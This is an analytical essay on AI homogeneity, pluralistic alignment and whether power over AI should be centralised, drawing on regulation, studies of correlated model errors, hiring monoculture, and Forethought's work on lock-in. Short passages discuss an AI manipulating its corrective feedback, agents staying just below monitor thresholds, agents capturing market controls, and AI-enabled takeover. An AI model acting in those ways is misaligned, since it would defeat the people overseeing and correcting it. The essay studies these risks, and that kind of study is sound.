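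Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This agreement is much weaker than the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the two governments have agreed to talk but have not announced any limit that either could check.

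### Rules about what models say

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) impose the most substantive norms. Any service that offers generated text, images or sound to the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony. It must not produce content that undermines state power or national unity. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

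A technical standard sets numerical thresholds for this. Providers keep one set of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot comply just by having its model avoid politics.

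Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) also concerns models' output. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Its main example of a forbidden dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it says includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Critics object that a government cannot require neutrality while deciding that one side of a live political argument is dogma.

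The two policies differ most in their reach. A company that ignores the American order loses federal customers but can sell the same model to everybody else. The Chinese measures exempt research and services that are not open to the public, but a company must follow them to lawfully serve the Chinese public. China's policy is therefore forced homogenisation, while the American order is a condition set by a large customer. The order could still affect other users, because companies may find it cheaper to train one model for everyone than a separate one for the government.

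A defender of the Chinese rules could say that a model consulted by hundreds of millions of people will reflect somebody's values, and that a government has a better claim to choose them than a private company. But the rules also restrict criticism of the government that wrote them, so officials may have as much trouble finding out what people think as Louis XIV's officials did when they counted forced conversions.

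### Many models, few companies

One public leaderboard hosted over 2,000 language models in 2025, but most of the money goes to a few firms. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of the market shares:

0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21² ≈ 0.28

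US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 0.18, and these three firms alone exceed that threshold. The shares may have changed since. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion in August. These figures include consumer subscriptions, so they are not directly comparable with Menlo's estimate.

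Market shares also don't show how different the products are. Rival companies may train on much the same internet text, and their models could give nearly the same answers.

### How similar the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 real requests to chatbots that have no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a product description. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model, studying more than 70 models and reporting 25 in detail. They compared the answers with software that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar wording and meaning get similar lists. Identical texts score 1 for similarity, and randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

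Answers from the same model were very repetitive, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both described a line of phone cases with phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching". Requests like this would not reveal the effect of China's content rules, which concern politics.

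The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two visible groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models. The river appeared in 90% of the metaphors for time and weaving in only 3%, and the rest were many rare comparisons. Their main objection is that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will score well above 0.2 even if their ideas differ. When they compared only answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. The original answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than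 the first comparison suggested.

Neither study measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. People might also choose the river often, since it is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that chatbots had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett (2025) provide better evidence because they compared models with people on creative tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's answers did.

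Similar wording can also hide different ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined code that people submitted to programming contests on Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. The text of the code became more alike, and more programmers started their random-number generators from 42, an old joke from a comic novel. Language models probably reinforce this habit. But Burtch found no evidence that the programmers' approaches to the problems had converged.

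Users can get more variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, for example by telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Shared mistakes matter more than shared metaphors, because people often use a second model to check the first. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong. Counting correct answers too could make accurate models look more alike than they are, since two very good models will agree on most questions by being right.

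On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This suggests that systems may make more similar errors as they improve.

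*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about the Colombian legal system. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Here too, some agreement beyond chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as machines. But shared errors still make a second opinion less useful. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, yet a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because the vote also included weaker models.

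*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimate probabilities for 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

The difference has a large effect on the value of a second or third opinion. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate, and each pair of errors has correlation *r*. Averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error, a standard measure of its size, by:

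[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

Averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.2 leaves 1.4/3 of the variance, so it removes about 53%. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging leaves 2.54/3 and removes only about 15%.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, so their errors coincide. Suppose a million qualified people apply to the same five employers, each using a model that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so about ten people are rejected everywhere they apply. If the employers use the same model, all five reject the same 100,000 people.

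The evidence is closer to a middle case, in which the five models give the same verdict half the time and otherwise err independently. The correlation between any two models' errors is then 0.5.

| How the errors relate | Qualified people rejected by all five | Majority of the five wrong | Wrong rejections in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 0.9% | 500,000 |
| Half shared | about 50,000 | 5.4% | 500,000 |
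| Fully shared | 100,000 | 10% | 500,000 |

The last column is the same in every row. In this example, monoculture concentrates mistakes on the same people and makes a majority vote less reliable, but it does not create more mistakes.

Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern in real hiring. They obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all scored by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played short computer games, and a model compared their play with that of current employees. The vendor had 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model. It also reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one person's applications usually depended on the same few games. The models rejected about 42% of applications on average. If every decision had been independent at that rate, roughly 3% of people who applied for four positions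 would have been rejected from all four, but 10% were. Among those who applied for ten, 4% were rejected from all ten, which is also more than chance would predict.

Some applicants may have been less suitable, and human recruiters might also have rejected them repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which researchers sent fictitious CVs to 108 large American companies, whose rejections were close to independent of one another. But the researchers had made the CVs equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would lead real employers to agree about applicants. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the vendor's effect.

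When the vendor ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant passed 52 of them. But a typical applicant would have needed to apply for about 25 positions to bring the risk of failing at all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The models were older and specialised, rather than chatbots.

Language models produce a similar pattern. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly picked language model to rank real CVs, about 20% got none. Switching to a different company's model therefore only partly prevents the same applicants from being rejected everywhere.

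Monoculture also has defenders, and a fuller simulation by Kim and colleagues found that it had some benefits for applicants. Each employer had one job to fill and made another offer if its first choice went elsewhere. Roughly the same number of people found work however alike the models were. When all the employers used the same model, the applicants who got offers received more of them and ended up with employers they liked better. People who could not apply widely also did better. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when choices were random, but only about twice as likely when all the employers used one model. Employers, however, did worse with a single randomly chosen model than with the latest model from each AI company.

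Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that someone fails everywhere, and conclude that it is less of a problem than critics think. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reaches a similar view using a mathematical model of a hiring market, in which there is a limit to how much monoculture can reduce overall welfare. These findings may not apply to safety, because an employer can hire another candidate, but there is no equivalent remedy if every system misses the same software flaw on the same day.

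### Three ways for one model to be plural

If rival models give much the same answers, one remedy is to make each model serve people who disagree. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three ways to do this, and researchers still use its terms. Sorensen and colleagues were reacting to the standard training method, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind that score well. The method treats disagreement among raters as noise, so if 60% of them prefer one answer, the model may learn to give it every time.

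Suppose someone asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the set of policies the public considers acceptable. A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user chooses, such as a shopkeeper's or a cyclist's. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population does, so if 55% of residents favour the ban, its answer is yes 55% of the time.

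Each approach suits different tasks. Giving a range of answers helps someone who wants advice, steering helps a company or a religious school that wants its own assistant, and matching a population helps a researcher who wants to pilot a survey. To give a range, someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and a model that lists every view may make a fringe opinion look as well supported as a common one. Steering by group can produce stereotypes. To match a population, someone must choose which one, and the model will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people in that population hold it. Sorensen and colleagues reported early evidence that standard training makes models worse at matching a population.

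### What the tests have found

Later work shows that pluralism is hard to measure. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can appear more plural just by listing more views, including some that nobody holds. It therefore uses both coverage (the share of people's views that the model includes) and validity (the share of the model's views that people support). If people hold five defensible views and a model lists eight, four of which match, its coverage is 80% but its validity is 50%.

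The software that scores answers may make it harder to train a model to give a range of them. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each of 750 answers and compared their ratings with those of language models and programs used in training. The automatic ratings tracked the human average much less closely when people disagreed or thought the answers about equally good. A company that trains on such ratings could push its model towards one favourite answer when people would accept several. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to train even a single small model to present several views. An earlier design needed a main model, several community models and another to summarise them.

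*Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether giving models information about how a particular organisation makes decisions would steer them to weigh evidence as it does. In one field, models that followed the organisation's reasoning to very different degrees were about equally accurate. Two banks could therefore each test a model on past loan decisions, get good scores, and not notice that it was applying somebody else's priorities.

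### Values that a model should refuse

Some critics think pluralism is the wrong goal. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that many widely held values help produce failed states and corruption, and that AI should not adopt them. Where officials routinely take bribes, a model that followed local norms would help users pay them. They propose that every model meet the same fixed minimum, which is to aim for competence within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. Beyond that minimum, models could adapt to different languages, customs and legitimate political choices.

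This is less opposed to pluralistic alignment than it sounds. Sorensen and colleagues also allow safety limits on what counts as a reasonable answer, and expect developers to rule out some perspectives, such as hate speech. The dispute is mainly about how much the floor should cover and whether it should come first, a question Walzer's thin morality also raised.

China's content rules are a hard case for the proposed floor because the floor's parts can conflict. Kazeev and Phan accept that a company may have to leave things out when a law demands it, and they want the company to disclose the omissions where it can. If a law requires a model to assert something false, they say the company must either obey or leave the market. Their floor does not resolve this conflict, which is most likely to arise where a government already imposes thick norms.

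A different objection is that plural answers can rest on categories nobody was allowed to question. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project with 30 community organisations to train an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. Participants then compared pairs of images, and the developers turned their judgements into training data by majority vote. People preferred the trained model's images to the original's more often than the reverse, but many comparisons ended without a preference. Some people may have found the images equally good, and others may have thought that a picture could not show whether a street was safe, but a majority vote does not distinguish between these reasons. Mushkani wants the people affected to have a say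 over the categories and the voting rule, and a right to appeal against them later. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) similarly treats alignment as continuing governance, in which institutions have to decide whose interests count and what trade-offs to accept.

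## One AI system or many: the arguments and the designs

A model that can answer from many points of view may still belong to one company or one government. Some people want a single authority to control the most powerful AI, while others want control divided among many parties that keep one another in check.

### The case for a single authority

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as something that controls the major features of its domain and can stop threats to its supremacy. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, a dominant AI or a strong set of self-enforcing global norms. The EA Forum's entry adds that humanity would only have to behave roughly like one coherent agent. A singleton therefore would not have to impose uniformity and could leave most customs and beliefs alone.

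The main argument for a single AI system comes from a 2019 paper in which Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* explains that a white ball is a technology that greatly improves human welfare, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, quoted by the economist Robin Hanson in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might then have to ban nuclear physics, or get rid of all glass, metal or sources of electric current.

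Applied to AI, the argument has five premises:

1. If invention continues, some technology will let a few people devastate civilisation. Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
2. So many people will be able to get this technology that at least one will use it, through malice or recklessness.
3. Today's governments can neither reliably catch such people beforehand nor make one another cooperate.
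4. Only much stronger policing and global governance could prevent the disaster.
5. Advanced AI is such a technology, or will help people make one.

The first four premises restate what Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. According to *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he leaves open whether it is true. Advocates of central control over AI have to add the fifth premise.

The second premise depends on how many people hold the technology. Suppose 1,000 people do, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it in any year. The chance that somebody uses it within 50 years is then about 39%. With ten holders it is about 0.5%.

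Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. The calculation also leaves out the danger from the authority itself. If a singleton had a 1% chance each year of becoming a tyranny, the chance of tyranny within 50 years would also be about 39%. The calculation leaves out defence too. Laboratories that can design a virus can also design vaccines, although an attacker may need to succeed only once.

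Even if all five premises are true, they do not justify imposing one set of values. A ban on a few weapons is a narrow rule that states can enforce on one another without agreeing about religion or politics, as they do with nuclear weapons. But inspectors only have to watch a limited number of nuclear plants. If people could make a comparable weapon at home, enforcing even this narrow ban would mean watching every home and intruding on most of private life.

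### Markets, elections and many owners

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib defend the opposite view in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). They ask whether each of the standard arguments for markets and democracy would survive advanced AI and the settlement of space. They conclude that most would, and that some would become stronger.

Their argument for markets begins with knowledge. An AI planner could process far more data than Soviet officials, but it would still need to get the data. People often discover how much they value a shorter commute only when they have to choose between two flats at different rents. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Goldstein and Salib argue that prices reveal this knowledge and may even create it. They add that where markets work perfectly, even a perfect planner could not make anyone better off without making someone else worse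 off.

Markets do not work perfectly when a deal harms outsiders, and Bostrom's argument is about extreme cases of this. Goldstein and Salib reply that such harms are almost always local, like car crashes, and that AI should make them easier to measure and tax. But an engineered pandemic would not be local, and a tax on it would come too late.

Their case for democracy relies more on leaders' incentives than on voters' wisdom. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. If he needs the support of only 500 generals, he can give each $2 million. If he needs 5 million voters, he can give each only $200, so he does better to spend the money on roads and schools that everyone can use. Voters can also correct errors without understanding policy, because they only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out.

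Goldstein and Salib accept that AI could break this system. If every AI had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that only carry out an owner's orders, capping the AIs' total share of the vote, or limiting how fast AIs can reproduce.

They also draw a different conclusion from the prospect of cheap weapons, arguing that rulers who fear their citizens have more reason to share wealth with them. This may be true of revolts, but even if a government satisfies nearly everyone, one person may still want to kill as many people as possible.

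### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) addresses the more immediate question of whether to merge the leading Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project closely tied to the US government, as some have proposed. AGI is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person can. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

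Merging Western AI companies into one project could end the race between them, which gives each a reason to neglect safety. It would also leave spies with fewer systems to attack, and the government would give those systems its best protection. Forethought doubts that either benefit is as large as it looks. Regulation could restrain the race too, and competing companies have reasons to expose one another's safety failures. A merged project would be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and harder.

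The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China could respond by merging its own projects or by blockading Taiwan. American politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to order a pause.

The clearest drawback of a single project is that it would concentrate power. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. Fewer outside experts would be able to notice if somebody had secretly trained the models to obey one person. A law could require the project to let other companies adapt and sell its models, but a government could repeal that law, whereas companies with rivals have to sell good products to keep their customers.

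Forethought thinks it very unclear whether centralising would do more good than harm, but its best guess is that it would do more harm because it would concentrate power. This weakly supports keeping several projects. It doesn't support Naam's future, in which almost everyone has powerful AI, because a handful of well-guarded companies would still be a long way from that.

### How many people should share power?

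Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how many people should hold power after AI has transformed the economy, if the only aim is the best possible future. It imagines an auction of the resources of space among four types of powerholder:

- **Bodhisattvas**, named after figures in Buddhism, want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. The model assumes that this is the right goal.
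- **Rivals** want distant space for something incompatible, such as leaving it untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
- **Easygoers**, who are the most common, want a good life nearby and care little about distant galaxies.
- **Destroyers** would ruin everything if they could.

Easygoers buy the nearby galaxies, and bodhisattvas and rivals divide the rest, which are cheap and hold nearly all the value. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, all equally rich, the future has *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value, or none if there is even one destroyer.

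Suppose *N* powerholders come at random from a population in which a share *p* are bodhisattvas, *q* are rivals and *d* are destroyers. The expected value is then about:

[1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*] × *p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − *d*)^*N*

The first factor is the chance that the group includes at least one bodhisattva or rival. The second is the share of value that bodhisattvas can then expect, and the third is the chance that the group includes no destroyer. Forethought describes the model in words and charts rather than with this formula, so the following figures are only an illustration. In them, *p* and *q* are both 1 in 10,000, and *d* varies.

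| Powerholders | *d* = 1 in 10,000 | *d* = 1 in 100,000 | *d* = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | near zero | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | near zero | near zero | 0.50 |

Adding people to a small group helps because the group probably has no bodhisattva yet. Once the group is so large that it almost certainly has one, each new member mainly raises the risk of including a destroyer. When 1 in 100,000 people is a destroyer, the value peaks at about 0.41 with roughly 15,000 powerholders.

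Forethought's inputs cover wide ranges. It puts bodhisattvas at between 1 in 4 people and 1 in a million, and makes what it calls a wild guess that destroyers are between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. When it includes destroyers, it finds that adding powerholders helps up to about 10,000. Its overall range is 10,000 to 1 million powerholders, partly because larger groups can pay for things that everyone values a little. Suppose a dollar spent on a shared good benefits each person a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on their own private project. Nobody would pay for the shared good alone, but if 2,000 people each contribute a dollar, each gets two dollars' worth of benefit for the dollar they gave up.

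One million people is about one in 8,000 people alive today. The model leaves out fairness and the tendency of coups to put bad people in charge, so its result is not a recommendation of oligarchy. Forethought thinks the true optimum is probably higher, and concludes that preventing a takeover by a small group matters more than preventing a gradual rise in inequality.

In the model, diversity matters mainly because it raises the chance that at least one person has the right answer. A future in which only rivals get their way counts as worthless, however much its inhabitants enjoy it. Leibo and colleagues, who think moral disagreement is permanent, would not accept that scoring. The model also assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as people picked at random do. Ten thousand officials from one ruling party might differ far less, as Forethought acknowledges. The auction also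 needs secure property and enforceable deals, which a struggle for power might destroy.

The model's most important assumption for the choice between one system and many is that nobody tries to stop destroyers. With a million powerholders, 1 in 100,000 of them destroyers, the expected value is almost zero. It would rise to about 0.45 if a shared authority caught 99 of every 100 destroyers. A narrow rule against mass destruction could therefore make it much safer to spread power widely, provided that the enforcers did not take over.

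### A medical assistant in two countries

Leibo and colleagues ask how AI should behave among people who will keep disagreeing. Suppose hospitals in two countries, Northland and Southland, use medical assistants based on the same model. Northland's doctors tell patients directly when they have cancer, while Southland's doctors usually tell the family first and let them decide how to break the news.

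Contextual grounding means giving the assistant the information a person in the room would have. If it receives only the question "What does this scan show?", it cannot distinguish a surgeon from a frightened patient, so its designers will tend to choose a bland answer that would be acceptable anywhere. To give a better answer, it needs the country, the user's role and perhaps the patient's history, so the hospital also needs strict privacy rules.

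Community customisation lets each country's hospitals set their own norms for delivering bad news, within wider legal limits. Continual adaptation means the assistant learns from praise and complaints. If more patients in Southland ask to hear the news themselves, it changes its usual practice without needing a new model.

Polycentric governance divides the decisions among several parties. The health ministry might control which drugs the assistant can recommend, the hospital might decide who sees a test result first, and the patient might choose how much detail to receive. The company that trained the original model would keep control of basic safety limits, such as a ban on inventing dosages.

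The difficult case is a patient in Southland who asks the assistant whether she has cancer. If the hospital speaks for the community, customisation puts her family's wishes ahead of her own. A general right to a truthful answer would protect her, but people in Southland might see it as a foreign custom, even if Northland considers it a neutral minimum. Leibo and colleagues argue that principles presented as minimal carry their designers' own cultural norms. Yet they leave the basic limits to the model's provider, so a company would still have to decide whether to guarantee that right. One compromise is to let any patient opt out of the local custom, much as the Westphalian treaty let religious minorities leave or worship at home.

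Customisation also cannot remove a flaw in the shared model. If the model misses a dangerous combination of drugs, the assistants in both countries could miss it too, however differently they speak to patients.

Leibo and colleagues consider the possibility of an AI powerful enough to manipulate the feedback meant to correct it. They want decentralised feedback that becomes stronger when something tries to manipulate it, but they do not explain how to build it. This is a serious gap, because continual adaptation depends on feedback that has not been manipulated.

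### A market of AI agents

Two members of the same group also worked on a proposal for governing large numbers of AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out tasks on their own. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of narrower agents that pass work to one another. In the hospital, a coordinating agent could send a scan to one specialist agent and a list of medicines to another, then combine their answers into a treatment plan that neither could have made alone.

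A network like this might gain dangerous abilities that nobody had found by testing the agents separately. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to trade inside a controlled market with four layers of protection.

**Market rules.** Each agent has an identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on risky work, such as recommending a prescription, the agent puts up a bond, which it loses if an independent overseer finds negligence. An automatic circuit breaker slows or stops trading if activity surges. Agents also pay for harm they do to others, for example by filling a shared medical database with duplicates that make searches slower and less accurate.

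**Basic safety for each agent.** An agent must pass tests before it enters the market, and authorised people must be able to shut it down along with any tasks it has passed to others.

People and software monitor for groups of agents that are becoming unusually capable or tightly connected. They keep some alarm thresholds secret so that agents cannot stay just below them.

**Law.** Courts assign liability, insurers charge more for risky agents, and regulators stop any group of agents from gathering too much computing power.

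Northland could require a doctor to approve every prescription, while Southland could require this only for dangerous drugs. Both could still recognise the same agent identities and safety certificates.

Tomašev and colleagues think a market of AI agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI because regulators can see what the agents send one another. Their layers of safeguards work best if each layer fails for different reasons. Since current models often make the same mistakes, AI overseers may miss the same dangers as the agents they check.

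The market also needs a central registry and somebody with the power to stop trading. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture these controls and use them against others. They also want international standards that leave no safe haven for dangerous agents. The result would be a plural system with fairly uniform safety rules, though most of it is still a proposal.

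### Would AI make a regime permanent?

If a badly designed system is locked in, people can no longer correct it. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could make lock-in possible on a scale no ruler has achieved. They think an institution could preserve a detailed set of values and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They assume that engineers can make AI reliably follow the institution's goals, and that the institution already dominates the world.

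The institution would keep many copies of its AI systems in different places. If three copies each make an error 1% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With eleven copies, the figure is below one in a billion. The institution could also return an AI to its original state before an important decision and have it check the reasoning of copies that had learned more. Voting protects only against independent errors, so if every copy misunderstands the founders in the same way, the institution will preserve that misunderstanding.

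Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four things that have made past regimes unstable and argue that AGI might remove each.

| Source of instability | Example | How AGI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign pressure | American warships and Tokugawa Japan | A world government would face no foreign state |
| Ageing and death | Changes of leader in the Soviet Union and China | AI rulers need not age or die |
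| New technology | The printing press and the Reformation | A dominant institution could outmatch any newcomer or halt research |
| Rebellion | The Japanese lords who overthrew the shogunate | AI soldiers and officials would not change sides |

The historical cases support some of these better than others. Foreign armies helped defeat the Edict of Restitution, and foreign ships exposed the weakness of the Tokugawa. Forethought repeats the claim that Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, which historians now reject. But the ban on French Protestantism outlasted Louis XIV by 72 years, so a ruler's death does not always bring change. Forethought also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years.

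Loyal AI officials would probably make a larger difference. The Index lost much of its force when states stopped enforcing it, and every persecution needed people willing to carry out orders. AI enforcers that really shared the regime's goals would not tire, take bribes or feel sympathy for the people they were persecuting, as human enforcers can.

Goldstein and Salib object that the argument starts with an institution that already has uncontested military and economic control of the world. No institution has ever had such control, and elections and the separation of powers exist partly to prevent one from gaining it. They see no obvious reason why people in liberal democracies would agree to create one. This is a good objection to treating lock-in as inevitable. But a group that seized power would not need the public's agreement, and the institutions that have prevented world domination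 so far have never had to deal with AGI. If both sides are right, preventing the initial takeover matters more than it did in the past, because people might not get a later chance to undo it.

AI could also lock in a pluralist settlement. Forethought suggests that groups with different values could design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them, so that they wouldn't have to rely on one another's promises. The Huguenots would have benefited from such a guarantee after they lost their fortresses. But AI could also keep enforcing a compromise after its terms were outdated. If an AI system had reliably enforced Lebanon's National Pact since 1943, Christians would still have six parliamentary seats for every five held by Muslims. Forethought allows for a better version, in which the arrangement resists every change except those made through an agreed process such as voting.

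### Exit, verification and renegotiation

Leaving a software supplier can be much easier than leaving a country was for religious minorities. A hospital that dislikes its AI assistant can change supplier, whereas Huguenots who left France risked prison. But changing supplier helps only if the other model is really different and the authorities allow the switch. Under one merged project, there might be no comparable alternative. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a world-dominating institution could even stop people from leaving to settle uninhabited parts of space.

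Some checks that worked for nuclear material will not work for AI. Inspectors can notice stolen plutonium because it is gone from the store. Someone who steals a model copies its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and leaves the original in place. Computer chips are easier to count, but a count does not show what people use them for. But Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make it cheaper to detect fraud and monitor whether people keep their agreements, which could help rival states trust one another.

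The same monitoring could help a government impose thick norms. Neither Tokugawa inspectors nor American school laws could control what parents taught at home. An AI that read private messages, or acted as a child's tutor and companion at home, might extend a government's control to much of that teaching. Imposing norms this way could still provoke a backlash, but parents would have fewer places to teach their children something different.

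Renegotiation may suffer most, because people can seldom renegotiate without bargaining power. Goldstein and Salib rely on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that the rich give the poor the vote because they fear a revolution and cannot otherwise credibly promise to share wealth. If AI soldiers make revolution hopeless and AI workers make strikes harmless, rulers have less reason to make that promise or keep it.

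Goldstein and Salib answer that AIs may have their own goals and bargain with rulers, and that new weapons could strengthen citizens as well as states. They also argue that a government funded by taxes from privately owned AI would still depend on the owners' cooperation. If one company owned all the AI, they think voters could tax it heavily or take it over. That would work only as long as the company's AI did not control the police and the army.
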